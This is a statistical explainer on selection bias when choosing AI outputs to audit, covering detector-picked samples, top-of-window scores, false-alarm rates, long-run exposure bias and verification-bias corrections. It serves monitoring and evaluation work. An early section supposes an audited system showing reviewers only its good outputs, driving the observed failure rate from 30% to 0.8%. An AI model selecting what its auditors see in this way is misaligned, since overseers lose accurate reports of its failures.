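# Selection bias when choosing which AI outputs to audit or measure

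## How outputs are chosen for audit, and what the choice does to the numbers

Selection bias is the error that enters a measurement when the cases someone examines differ systematically from the cases the measurement describes. Audits of AI systems are prone to it because a deployed chatbot or coding agent produces far more output than any team can read, so a rule or a person chooses a small part of it to review. The system will look worse than it is if that choice favours bad outputs, and better if it favours good ones.

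The way outputs are chosen for audit can greatly change the measured error rate. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) reports the grades that a panel of language models gave to machine translations from Pali. The panel found major errors in 28.0% of the 500 translations that a preliminary score ranked as riskiest, and in 6.9% of all 3,000 it graded, a set deliberately heavy in risky items. Weighting each risk group by its size in the full corpus of 46,479 translations lowers the figure to 2.9%. If the panel's grades are right, all three figures are correct, but only the last estimates how common major errors are across the corpus.

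### From outputs to a reported number

An output, or sample, is one thing the system produced: an answer, an action, or the full transcript of an agent's run. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools as it goes. A window is a group of outputs from the same period or batch, such as one day's conversations or four attempts at the same task. The selector is whatever decides which outputs anyone sees, and it takes one or a few from each window. A human or model reviewer judges whether each selected output is a failure. Somebody then reports a number based on these judgments, and readers take it as a fact about the system.

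The selector may be a detector, meaning a classifier or model that gives each output a suspicion score. PaperBench, a benchmark that tests agents on replicating research papers, uses a similar method. An automated judge searches the agents' logs for blacklisted web addresses and flags the runs that contain them for review (*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, 2026). Or the selector may be the audited system, as when an agent makes several attempts at a task and submits one. Developers also select when they run many evaluations and publish the best results.

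Auditors rarely read outputs at random. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide to reading transcripts, treats reading every transcript as impractical for large datasets and allows random or strategic sampling. Its suggestions for strategic sampling include runs that hit a token limit, runs with tool errors, and successes that took suspiciously few steps, since the model may have found an unintended shortcut. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes giving auditors wide discretion to choose what they check, whether for its importance, for its novelty, or to cover different parts of an organisation.

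Whether a selection method distorts the result depends on the target quantity, the number the audit is meant to estimate. This is most often the base rate, the share of all outputs, selected or not, that fail. Other audits look for the worst case or measure a detector's recall, the share of failures it flags. For example, sending each day's most suspicious output to a reviewer is a sensible way to look for the worst case, but it gives a very poor estimate of the base rate.

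### One output in four

A small example shows how much the results can differ. Suppose each output fails independently with probability 0.3. Outputs come in windows of four, and a reviewer who never makes mistakes sees one from each window.

If the pick is random, the reviewer sees a failure 30% of the time.

If a perfect detector picks the output, the reviewer sees a failure whenever the window of four contains one. All four outputs are good with probability $0.7^4 \approx 0.24$, so the reviewer sees a failure in the other 76% of windows.

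Finally, the audited system itself might choose which of the four outputs to show. If it can identify its good outputs without error and always shows one when there is one, the reviewer sees a failure only when all four outputs fail. The probability of that is $0.3^4 = 0.0081$, or 0.8%.

| Who picks | Chance that the reviewer sees a given failure | Chance that the reviewer sees a given good output | Failure rate among outputs seen |
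|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 25% | 25% | 30% |
| Perfect detector | 63.3% | 8.6% | 76% |
| System that knows its good outputs | 0.7% | 35.4% | 0.8% |

The highest of these failure rates is more than ninety times the lowest, for the same system and the same reviewer. A developer who could tell good runs from bad and published the best of four would also get the rate in the bottom row. An auditor with sound hunches would get a rate closer to the one in the middle row. Real selectors are imperfect, and their rates fall somewhere in between. For a detector, the exact rate depends on how its scores rank failures within the window, which is a problem in order statistics (the theory of ranked samples).

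### The general rule

The table is based on an identity that holds for any selector. The identity uses the inclusion probability, the chance that a given output goes to review, which a proper sampling design fixes in advance. *A note on efficient audit sample selection* (Boeschoten, Scholtus and van Delden, 2021) defines it for audits in general as the expected value of an indicator that equals 1 if the unit enters the audit sample and 0 if it doesn't. In a simple random sample of $n$ units out of $N$, every unit has the same inclusion probability, $n/N$. A detector or a self-selecting system also gives each output some chance of selection, though usually nobody has written it down.

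Call that chance $\pi$, and let $Y$ be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. (Any other score would do just as well.) Each output counts towards the selected group in proportion to its $\pi$, so the mean of $Y$ among selected outputs is $E[Y\pi]/E[\pi]$. Subtracting the overall mean gives

$$E[Y \mid \text{selected}] - E[Y] = \frac{E[Y\pi] - E[Y]\,E[\pi]}{E[\pi]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,\pi)}{E[\pi]}.$$

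The bias is the covariance between failing and getting picked, divided by the average chance of getting picked. If failures and good outputs are equally likely to reach the reviewer, the covariance is zero and so is the bias. The perfect detector picks failures with probability 0.633 and good outputs with probability 0.086. The covariance is then $0.3 \times 0.7 \times (0.633 - 0.086) = 0.115$, and dividing by the average chance of 0.25 gives 0.46, the difference between the true failure rate of 30% and the 76% found among audited outputs. For the self-selecting system, the same calculation gives −0.29, the drop from 30% to 0.8%.

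Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, states the identity using whether each unit was actually sampled, rather than its chance of being sampled as in the version above, and traces it to work by Hartley and Ross in 1954. Meng's form is plain algebra and requires no assumption about how the sample was selected. Meng also rewrites it as a product of three factors: the correlation between a unit's value and its presence in the sample; $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$, where $f$ is the share of the population in the sample; and the standard deviation of the values.

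The number of outputs reviewed appears in neither version, except as a share of the whole, so a larger sample selected the same way doesn't reduce the bias. Running the four-output audit for a year instead of a week adds windows, but each goes through the same selector, so the covariance doesn't change and only the margin of error shrinks. The perfect detector's picks give a failure rate of 76%, plus or minus about 2.6 points after 1,000 windows and 0.3 after 100,000, while the base rate is 30%. Reading more of each window does reduce the bias, though slowly. If the detector sends its top two outputs from each window, 55% of what the reviewer sees are failures, and with three it is 40%. The figure reaches 30% only when the reviewer reads all four, so nothing is being selected.

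Meng compares sampling to tasting soup, where one spoonful is enough for a pot of any size if the cook has stirred it. He measures the effect of selection bias by asking how large a random sample would have the same average squared error as the selected one. From a large survey of the 2016 US election, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. Even with a correlation that small, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, are only as accurate as a random sample of about 400. In the running example, the error of 46 points is about as large as the standard deviation of a single random verdict ($\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7} = 0.458$), so a perfect detector's picks from a million windows estimate the base rate about as accurately as one output drawn at random.

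*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) documents such losses in practice. It compared three surveys with official counts of Americans who had received a first COVID-19 dose. A survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week was 17 percentage points too high by May 2021, and its April estimate was only as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people. An online panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by random sampling of postal addresses, stayed close to the official figure, and its 95% intervals contained that figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Facebook survey also got the trend wrong, because its error had been only a few points in January.

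### Searching for failures and measuring how common they are

Selecting outputs that are likely to be failures still makes sense when the aim is to find failures. In 1,000 windows, the reviewer with the perfect detector finds about 760 failures and the random reader finds about 300, for the same amount of reading. The selection misleads when someone treats the share of failures among the selected outputs as the failure rate for all outputs.

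Financial auditors make this distinction formally. *AU Section 9350*, an interpretation from the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US public companies, reserves the term "audit sampling" for testing some of the items in an account or class of transactions to evaluate a characteristic of the whole. The term doesn't cover examining a few transactions without intending to extend the conclusion to the rest.

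In AI, people most easily confuse the two in red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to see what it can be made to do. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that red teaming often serves as an "existence proof", a demonstration that some bad behaviour is possible, and that this use needs no rate. Attack success rates are harder to interpret because they depend on how many tries count as one attempt. If a single response to a prompt is harmful with probability $p$, then at least one of $K$ responses is harmful with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p$ at 1% and 392 responses, that is 98%. (The perfect detector's 76% comes from the same formula, with $p = 0.3$ and $K = 4$.) Both 1% and 98% can be correct for the same prompt because they estimate different target quantities.

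*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* calculates the chance that a set of audits will find a failure. If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, which then triggers closer scrutiny. The formula, $1 - 0.75^{17}$, gives every audit the same 25% chance of finding a failure, as though the auditors picked at random. Auditors who follow good risk cues will find a failure sooner, and those with bad instincts may take longer. Either way, if they chose all 17 contributions for importance or novelty and 5 fail, 5/17 is not an estimate of how often contributions fail overall.

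An audit can both search for defects and estimate how common they are by using a separate sample for each. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) does this for a collection of Slovak web pages, but the same design applies to AI outputs. An AI agent looks for defects and chooses which documents to read, up to 300 a run. A native speaker then judges documents from each kind of defect the agent reported, mixed with 40 drawn uniformly from the corpus, and those 40 supply the base rate. With only 40 documents, the margin of error is wide (about nine percentage points either way if one document in ten were defective), but the agent's choices don't bias the estimate.

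The other approach is to make suspicious items more likely to be sampled without excluding the rest. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. Items with higher risk scores are more likely to be drawn, and a small constant keeps every item's chance above zero. The estimate corrects for these unequal chances by dividing each sampled item's contribution by its chance of being drawn. User reports would have been a cheaper source, but they are also a biased sample, because many harms go unreported and some people don't report content they went looking for. Across policies, the measured rate correlated only weakly with confirmed reports.

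### Precision, recall and fresh data

A detector's precision is the share of flagged outputs that are failures, and its recall is the share of failures that it flags. If 300 of 1,000 outputs are failures and the detector flags 200 outputs, 150 of which are failures, its precision is 75% and its recall is 50%. Neither number is the base rate of failure, which is 30%. A reviewer who reads only the flagged outputs will see failures three times out of four and may well think the system is much worse than it is.

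Precision is easier to measure than recall, since the flagged outputs are few and somebody is already reading them. Measuring recall requires finding the failures among the unflagged outputs. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) audited labels that an AI model assigned to job postings. The property of interest was present in 13% of postings, and the model missed 55% of those. A random sample of 250 postings would contain only about 18 misses, which would be the audit's only evidence about them. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which tested automated judges on customer-transaction agents, reports an extreme case in which a judge flagged nothing where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The judge's recall there was zero, its precision was undefined, and its reported defect rate of 0% put no upper limit on the true rate.

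Reusing an old audit to estimate such error rates is risky for the same reason. Boeschoten and colleagues show that uneven selection is harmless if background characteristics with a known distribution fully explain it, but not if the chance of an audit also depends on the error-prone measurement itself, as it does when auditors mostly open outputs that a detector flagged.

Selection can also inflate a finding through luck, which can be corrected by measuring again on outputs or test items that played no part in the selection. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, looked for properties of test questions that were associated with errors by the model Claude Haiku 4.5. They split 160 questions in half, picked out the strong patterns in the first half, and measured them again in the second. In the strongest pattern, questions requiring a long chain of lookups had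 a higher error rate than the rest, by 67 percentage points in the first half and 48 in the second. Six patterns passed the checks in both halves. The three with the largest gaps in the first half all shrank in the second, and the three with the smallest all grew, as one would expect if luck had affected their ranking in the first half. But five of the six involve the same long chains, so they are closer to one independent example than to six.

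## A detector picks the highest-scoring output in each window

Top-of-window selection sends only the highest-scoring output of each window to review. A team that can read one transcript a day might well choose that transcript this way. The reviewer will see high scores whatever the system is doing, because the highest of many scores tends to be high. How high it is depends on how many outputs the window contains and how much of each score is error.

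### How the top score grows with the window

Suppose a window holds $N$ outputs whose scores are independent draws from the same distribution, and let $F(x)$ be the probability that a single score is at most $x$. The top score is at most $x$ only if all $N$ scores are, so

$$P(\text{top score} \le x) = F(x)^N.$$

For standard normal scores (mean 0, standard deviation 1), about one output in 44 scores above 2. With 100 outputs per window, the highest score is above 2 in about 90% of windows, since $1 - 0.977^{100} \approx 0.90$.

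The expected top score is $N\int x\,F(x)^{N-1}f(x)\,dx$, where $f$ is the density of a single score. For normal scores this integral has no convenient general solution, so statisticians long relied on tables. Tippett had published one for the distribution of the largest value in 1925, covering samples of up to 1,000, as Harter (1961) recounts. A short formula now does nearly as well. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, approximate the expected maximum as

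$$(0.2069\,\ln\ln N + 0.942)^4.$$

The formula gives an expected top score of 1.54 for $N = 10$, 2.50 for 100 (the exact value is 2.51) and 3.24 for 1,000. The companion formula for the standard deviation of the maximum gives 0.59, 0.43 and 0.35, so the top score also varies less from window to window as windows get larger. A reviewer who gets the top output of every 100 will keep seeing scores around 2.5, even if the system never fails.

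### How much of the top score is error

Detectors make mistakes, and picking the top score favours mistakes in one direction. Write each score as $S = T + E$, where $T$ is the output's true severity and $E$ is the detector's error. If both are normal with mean zero and independent of each other, the expected severity of an output with score $s$ is

$$E[T \mid S = s] = s\,\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}.$$

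If both variances equal 1, the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, and the expected top score of 100 outputs is $2.51 \times 1.414 \approx 3.55$. The fraction in the formula is one half, so the expected severity of the top-scoring output is only 1.77.

| Outputs in the window | Expected top score | Expected true severity of the top-scoring output | Expected severity of the worst output in the window |
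|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

This is regression to the mean. A score of 3.55 can come from a very severe output that the detector scored accurately or a moderately severe one that it overrated. Moderately severe outputs are much more common, so a very high score is usually partly due to upward error. The overstatement grows with the window size, from 1.09 points at $N = 10$ to 2.29 at $N = 1{,}000$.

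Scoring the output again can expose the error only if the error varies between runs. If the detector is a language model and all of $E$ is run-to-run variation, a second score for the top output of 100 will average 1.77. The winner's curse in published benchmark scores works the same way. But if the error is the same every time, such as a tendency to score certain phrases too high, the second score will be just as inflated as the first, and noticing the error takes a reviewer who doesn't share that tendency.

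The top-scoring output is also often not the worst one. When the error variance equals the variance in severity, the correlation between score and severity is 0.71. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives the chance that the same item ranks first on two correlated normal measures. For two items it is $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(r)/\pi$, which is 75% at a correlation of 0.71. In simulations with six items, an even chance requires a correlation of about 0.70, so this detector would find the worst output of six about half the time. With 100 items, an even chance requires a correlation of 0.91, so the error variance must be about a fifth of the variance in severity. Missing the worst output may not matter much if the detector's pick is nearly as bad, but it matters more if someone reports the pick as the worst thing the system did that day.

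In practice, some kinds of output have noisier scores than others, and these reach the top more often than their severity warrants. Short texts are a clear example, because many text detectors average over tokens (words or pieces of words) and a short text has few. *OpenMarkX* (2025) tested a detector for watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns that mark a text as machine-written. With a threshold set on human texts of 200 tokens, the detector wrongly flagged 0.2% of texts of that length, 1.4% at 100 tokens, 8.2% at 50 and 22.4% at 25. At these rates, in a window of 90 unwatermarked texts of 200 tokens and 10 of 25 tokens, the detector would flag about 0.2 of the long texts and 2.2 of the short ones on average. The short texts would be a tenth of the window but produce more than nine tenths of the false flags.

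*How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) finds a similar effect in Binoculars, a detector of AI-written text. Human texts get the same average score at every length, but the spread is wider for short ones, and a threshold meant to flag 5% of human texts flags 29.4% of those with a length of 10. For another score in the same paper, the long-text threshold is instead too cautious on short texts and misses machine-written ones. Anyone using a detector on outputs of mixed length should therefore check whether it wrongly flags short human texts or misses short machine-written ones.

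### False alarms per window

Some teams review the top output only if its score passes a threshold. Let $a$ be the chance that a harmless output passes. A window of $N$ independent harmless outputs then raises a false alarm with probability

$$1 - (1-a)^N.$$

A detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs ($a = 1\%$) will raise a false alarm in 63% of windows containing 100 harmless outputs ($N = 100$). To keep false alarms to 5% of windows, the rate per output has to be $1 - 0.95^{1/100}$, or about 0.05%. For standard normal scores, that means raising the threshold from 2.33 to 3.28, which also makes the detector miss more real failures.

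Published false-alarm rates can be per output or per window. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false-alarm risk of a step-by-step monitor as the chance that it raises an alarm at any step of a safe sequence. Here the sequence is the window and its steps are the outputs. A 5% risk under this definition is a much stronger claim than a 5% error rate per step.

The threshold can be set without working out $a$. *E-valuator* (2025), a method for monitoring agents while they work, takes calibration runs that should not raise an alarm and records the highest score each one reaches at any step. It then sets the threshold near the top of those maxima, so that at most a chosen share $\alpha$ of such runs would exceed it. Since the calibration runs are only a sample, the method adds a safety margin so that this limit holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, where the user picks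 $\delta$. Counting the chance of an unlucky calibration set, the overall false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha + \delta$.

Calibrating on the maximum score from each run accounts for differences in run length and for dependence between scores within a run, because each maximum already reflects both. The guarantee requires new runs to resemble the calibration runs. If agents start taking on longer tasks, the old maxima will be too low and false alarms will become more frequent.

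### Correlated outputs count for less

The formulas above assume that the outputs' scores are independent. Outputs from the same day often share a prompt template, a user or a bug, which makes their scores rise and fall together. If a window of 100 consists of ten groups of ten identical outputs, it has only ten independent scores, so the effective $N$ is 10. The expected top score is then 1.54 instead of 2.51, and at $a = 1\%$ the false-alarm rate is 9.6% instead of 63%.

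When scores are partly correlated, the effective $N$ depends on which quantity is being calculated. Suppose 100 standard normal scores all have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. Half of the variance is then shared by the whole window and doesn't create differences between outputs. The expected top score falls to $\sqrt{1-0.5} \times 2.51 \approx 1.77$, about the same as for 16 independent outputs. But at $a = 1\%$ the window raises a false alarm about 23.5% of the time, about the same as for 27 independent outputs. The shared part of the scores sometimes raises the whole window enough to trigger an alarm, but it averages to zero, so it doesn't change the expected top score.

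A team can estimate the second kind of effective $N$ from its own records. If a share $g$ of windows known to be harmless contain at least one score above the threshold, then

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\ln(1-g)}{\ln(1-a)}.$$

Treating correlated observations as independent can make evidence look far stronger than it is. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave agents arithmetic word problems and a calculator that sometimes returned a wrong value. In one setting, a detector could determine for 460 wrong values whether the model nemotron-3-ultra had used them, and it had used none. If these observations were independent, the 95% upper limit on the true rate of use would be 0.65%. However, they came from at most 30 runs, some of which looped and called the calculator over a hundred times, and Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka warn against counting them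 as independent. With one observation per run, the limit would be 9.5%.

### Fixed quotas hide quiet days and bursts

When a detector picks the highest-scoring output in each window without a threshold, reviewers get one output per window, whatever the window contains. If each window is a day, they read a harmless output on a day with no failures and miss all but one of the failures on a day with many.

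In a hypothetical two-week review, a perfect detector picks one output a day, and each week has seven failures. In the first week, all seven failures happen on Tuesday, so the reviewer sees one failure and six harmless outputs. In the second week, one failure happens each day, so every output the reviewer sees is a failure. The share of reviewed outputs that fail rises from 14% to 100% while the number of failures stays the same, because the reviewer is measuring the share of days with at least one failure.

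Changes in traffic also distort the comparison. If 1% of outputs fail independently, a perfect detector picks a failure in 39% of windows of 50 outputs and in 87% of windows of 200. A product that quadruples its traffic and keeps daily windows will therefore seem to have got much worse, even if the kind of outputs it produces hasn't changed. The expected top score will also rise, from 2.25 to 2.75.

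Reviewing a fixed percentage of outputs removes most of the effect of traffic, but the results still depend on the quota. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied false successes, in which an agent tells a customer it has completed a task but the database shows it hasn't. Advani ranked the runs with a simple classifier based on word patterns and calculated what a reviewer would find in the top 5%, 10% and 20%. Precision times the share flagged equals recall times the base rate, because both give the share of all runs that are flagged failures. The published figures therefore imply a base rate of about 7%, which sets the best result any detector could achieve at each quota.

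| Share of runs flagged | Precision | Highest possible precision | Recall | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72% | 100% | 51% | 71% |
| 10% | 50% | 70% | 72% | 100% |
| 20% | 31% | 35% | 89% | 100% |

The precision of 31% is close to the maximum possible. Even a perfect detector would reach only 35%, because the 20% quota requires flagging nearly three times as many runs as there are false successes. On a day with no false successes, every flagged run would be a false alarm.

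The same arithmetic casts doubt on one of the paper's comparisons. At a 10% quota, the best language-model judge had a recall of 13%, against the classifier's 72%, and Advani concludes that the classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes for the same amount of review. But the judge's precision was 58%, which implies that about 45% of the runs it was tested on were false successes. That fits the deliberately balanced set the paper assembled for testing judges. Even a perfect detector with a 10% quota could find only about 22% of the false successes in such a set. The classifier does seem better, since it ranks a random false success above a random true success about 83% of the time, compared with 64% for the judge. But the four-to-eightfold difference reflects both the quality of the two detectors and the different mixes of runs they were tested on.

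### Working back to the failure rate

Since window size has a known effect, it is tempting to undo it. If outputs fail independently with probability $p$ and a perfect detector picks one output from each window of $N$, the share of reviewed outputs that fail is $q = 1 - (1-p)^N$. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1 - (1-q)^{1/N}.$$

In the running example, with windows of four and 76% of reviewed outputs failing, the formula correctly returns 30%.

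The formula needs a perfect detector because it treats every harmless pick as proof that the whole window was harmless. With a real detector, a harmless pick may only mean that a failure scored lower. If the detector's scores are pure noise, the picks are random, 30% of them fail, and the formula converts this to a failure rate of 8.5%. The error grows with window size. If 1% of outputs fail and each window holds 100, a useless detector yields an estimate of 0.01%, a hundred times too low. In both cases the correct estimate is $q$ itself, but nobody can know that without knowing how good the detector is.

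The formula assumes that outputs fail independently. When failures cluster, more windows contain none, so the formula underestimates the failure rate. In the earlier example, each window has ten groups of ten identical outputs. If 1% of groups fail, a perfect detector finds a failure in 9.6% of windows, and the formula with $N = 100$ gives a failure rate of 0.1% instead of 1%. A failure rate that changes over time causes a similar error. If it is 2% in half of the windows and zero in the rest, the average is 1%, but the formula gives 0.57%.

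The result isn't a safe lower bound on the failure rate, even though these errors all make the system look better than it is. If failures are spread more evenly than chance would produce, say exactly one in every window of 100, then every pick is a failure and the formula returns 100% when the true rate is 1%. The estimate is also very unstable when nearly all picks fail. With $N = 100$, a $q$ of 99% gives 4.5% and a $q$ of 99.9% gives 6.7%, and distinguishing the two takes thousands of windows.

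### Long runs get selected more often

An agent's run is itself a window of steps, and the agent determines its length. Any rule that selects runs in which something happened at least once will favour long runs. If a detector wrongly flags one harmless step in a thousand, it will flag 2% of harmless runs with 20 steps and 39% of those with 500.

In their calculator experiment, Adeniji and colleagues measured how much this can distort a result. Eight models each worked through 500 problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, twice, with different random faults each time. Each calculator call had a 15% chance of returning a plausible wrong value, such as 29 instead of 30. The prompt included no warning that the calculator might be wrong. Although the faults were random, comparing the accuracy of runs with and without a fault is not enough to measure their effect.

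For nemotron-3-ultra, this comparison gives a gap of roughly 26 percentage points, mostly because of how the comparison sorts the runs. A run with two calls has a 28% chance of containing a fault ($1 - 0.85^2$), and a run with 20 calls has a 96% chance. This model often got stuck and called the calculator repeatedly. On one set of 30 problems, it made 1,148 calls, while gpt-oss-120b made 66. Its long runs were often failing anyway. Of 1,000 runs, 79 hit the step limit and another 49 stopped without an answer. The group with faults therefore contained most of the struggling runs, whether or not a fault had caused the struggle. The paper calls this exposure bias.

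To avoid this bias, Adeniji and colleagues compared runs by whether the first calculator call was faulty. Whether that call is faulty is decided before the run can go wrong, so it can't depend on how long the run lasts. Accuracy was 87.7% after a correct first call and 79.3% after a faulty one, a gap of 8.4 percentage points with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 16.3. They describe the naive figure as a threefold overstatement.

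The two gaps measure slightly different things. Runs with a correct first call could still have faults later, and the 8.4 points are the effect of one early fault, so several faults in one run might do more harm. But only the first-call comparison has the random assignment needed for a causal reading. It also shows a large effect for Llama-3.1-70B, which never repeated a calculation and whose accuracy fell from 77.4% to 23.6% after a faulty first call.

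Loops also caused errors in one of the study's detectors, which was meant to find runs in which the model had checked the tool's answer but counted any repeated calculation as a check. One author reviewed 90 runs, chosen partly by the detectors' flags, and disagreed with this detector on 14 of the 81 runs where a comparison was possible. In 12 of those 14, the detector counted a check that the reviewer didn't accept. Ten of the 14 runs came from nemotron-3-ultra. A sample of careful runs selected by this label would therefore include a good number in which the model was stuck in a loop.

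Because flags had guided that review, the choice of runs might have caused the disagreement. Two annotators who could not see the labels then judged 40 runs drawn at random, and their agreement with the detector was no better. Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.28 for one annotator and −0.18 for the other, compared with 0.29 in the original review. The annotators' kappa with each other was also only 0.29, so much of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as a check.

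Long runs are also harder to diagnose. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) tested methods for finding the step at which a failed run went decisively wrong. Existing methods found it in 35–50% of short runs and fewer than 15% of long ones. The paper's own method found it in a little over 20% of the longest runs. A selector that favours long runs therefore sends reviewers the cases where automated tools are least able to help find the cause.

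## Failures the detector never selects

Reviewers who read only the outputs a detector flags can count its false alarms but not its misses. Statisticians call this partial verification. The detector classifies every output, but its result determines which ones reviewers check for their true status.

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs and 100 of them fail. A detector flags 200 outputs, including 60 of the failures.

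| | Failures | Good outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,760 | 9,800 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Reading all 200 flagged outputs fills in the top row and gives the correct precision, 60/200 = 30%. Recall is 60/100, but 40 of those 100 failures are in outputs nobody has read. The review would have found the same 60 failures if the detector had missed none, or 4,000. Recall calculated from the reviewed outputs alone is always 100%, because the detector flagged every failure in them.

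Even the measured precision is only right if reviewers read all the flagged outputs or a random subset of them. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, a review of the same problem in medicine, explains that predictive values (the medical term that covers precision) are unbiased when the decision to verify a patient depends only on the test result, but can be biased when it also depends on other information about the patient. A team that has time to read only 50 of its 200 flagged outputs and starts with the most alarming ones will probably overstate its detector's precision.

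### A correction from medical testing

Partial verification arises in medical research because the definitive test for a disease is often expensive or invasive. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* gives the example of the exercise stress test for heart disease. Patients who test positive usually get coronary angiography, which settles the diagnosis, but those who test negative usually don't unless something else suggests disease. The same source cites a review by Greenes and Begg of 145 studies from 1976–1980, in which 26% had a verification bias that their authors hadn't recognised. Another review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies.

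Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. As *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes it, the method takes the proportions with and without the condition among verified patients and uses them to calculate the expected numbers among the unverified. For a detector, let $n_1$ and $n_0$ be the numbers of flagged and unflagged outputs, and let $r_1$ and $r_0$ be the shares of failures among the reviewed outputs in each group. The corrected recall is

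$$\widehat{\text{recall}} = \frac{r_1 n_1}{r_1 n_1 + r_0 n_0}.$$

If reviewers read 300 random unflagged outputs and find one failure, $r_0$ is 1/300. The estimated number of misses is then $9{,}800/300 \approx 33$, and estimated recall is $60/92.7 \approx 65\%$.

The correction assumes that failures are no more likely to be reviewed than good outputs with the same verdict and recorded characteristics. The standard name for this assumption is "missing at random", which Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026) use in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, a paper on algorithms that search electronic health records.

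When reviewers sample some kinds of output more heavily than others, they need a record of each output's kind to estimate the detector's misses correctly. Suppose the 9,800 unflagged outputs consist of 1,800 long agent runs with 30 failures and 8,000 short chats with 10. Reviewers choose 200 long runs and 100 chats, at random within each kind, and on average find about 3.5 failures. Scaling up the combined failure rate to all 9,800 outputs gives 113 misses and a recall of 35%. Scaling up each kind separately gives the correct figures of 40 misses and 60% recall.

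Such an adjustment is impossible if reviewers don't record why they opened each transcript. A reviewer might open an unflagged transcript because a colleague mentioned that the user was angry. Failures would then be over-represented among the reviewed unflagged transcripts, and the detector would seem to miss more than it does.

A team may also check unflagged outputs by a weaker standard than flagged ones. In the study of a breast cancer test behind *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, some women had no tissue diagnosis at first, and doctors judged whether they had cancer by what happened over the next 18 months. Treating an unflagged output as good because no user complained is a similar shortcut, and a riskier one if users can't easily recognise a failure.

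### What 300 unflagged outputs can show

The correction gives the right number of misses on average, but the estimate from a single audit can be far off. If 40 of 9,800 unflagged outputs are failures, a random sample of 300 contains an average of 1.2 failures.

| Failures found in the 300 | Chance of this result | Estimated misses | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 36% | 33 | 65% |
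| 2 | 22% | 65 | 48% |
| 3 | 9% | 98 | 38% |

The true recall is 60%, which isn't among the possible estimates. Finding no failures in the sample doesn't show that the detector misses nothing. If 1% of the unflagged outputs failed, 300 random draws would still contain no failures about 5% of the time ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$). A sample with no failures is therefore compatible with about 98 misses, or a recall of only 38%. Tang and colleagues give an exact formula for this case, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error on the upper side instead of 5%. For these numbers, it allows up to 117 misses, or a recall as low as 34%.

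These limits assume that reviewers recognise every failure they read. If they recognise only 80%, a clean sample of 300 is compatible with about 122 misses.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, showed that the correction is unstable when reviewers find few misses. They used AUC, the chance that a test ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In one simulated dataset, varying the number of false negatives between 0 and 4 moved the corrected AUC between 0.550, which is nearly useless, and 0.852, which is good.

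Reading more unflagged outputs improves the recall estimate, but it takes a lot of reading, which the detector was supposed to make unnecessary. By the variance formula in Tang and colleagues, estimating recall to within 10 percentage points in the running example would take about 3,500 unflagged outputs, more than a third of the total.

### Tests of the correction on health records

Tang and colleagues tested a design in which reviewers read the charts of all flagged patients and a random sample of the rest. They simulated 162 scenarios, varying how common the disease was, how well the algorithm performed, how its misses were distributed and how many charts reviewers read. Each scenario had 2,000 simulated groups of 3,000 patients.

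Treating all the reviewed charts as one random sample overstated recall by 13 percentage points on average. It also understated specificity, the share of healthy patients the algorithm correctly leaves unflagged, by 38 points. Precision was unaffected because reviewers had read every flagged chart. In the 10,000-output example, the same mistake would be worse. A pool of 200 flagged and 300 unflagged outputs contains about 61 failures, 60 of them flagged, so recall would appear to be 98%. The detector would also appear to flag 32% of good outputs, when it actually flags 1.4%.

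Weighting each chart by the inverse of its chance of selection removed nearly all of the bias, leaving estimated recall about half a point too high. The 95% intervals contained the true value about 96% of the time, but they were 23 points wide on average, even though the disease affected 5% to 20% of the simulated patients and AI failures may well be rarer.

Further simulations made the sampling slightly non-random. Among unflagged patients with similar risk scores, the odds of a review were 1.2 times as high for those with the disease. Even this small preference made the estimates of recall too low, and the intervals contained the true value less often. Letting an auditor swap a few dull-looking transcripts for interesting ones could bias an AI audit in the same way.

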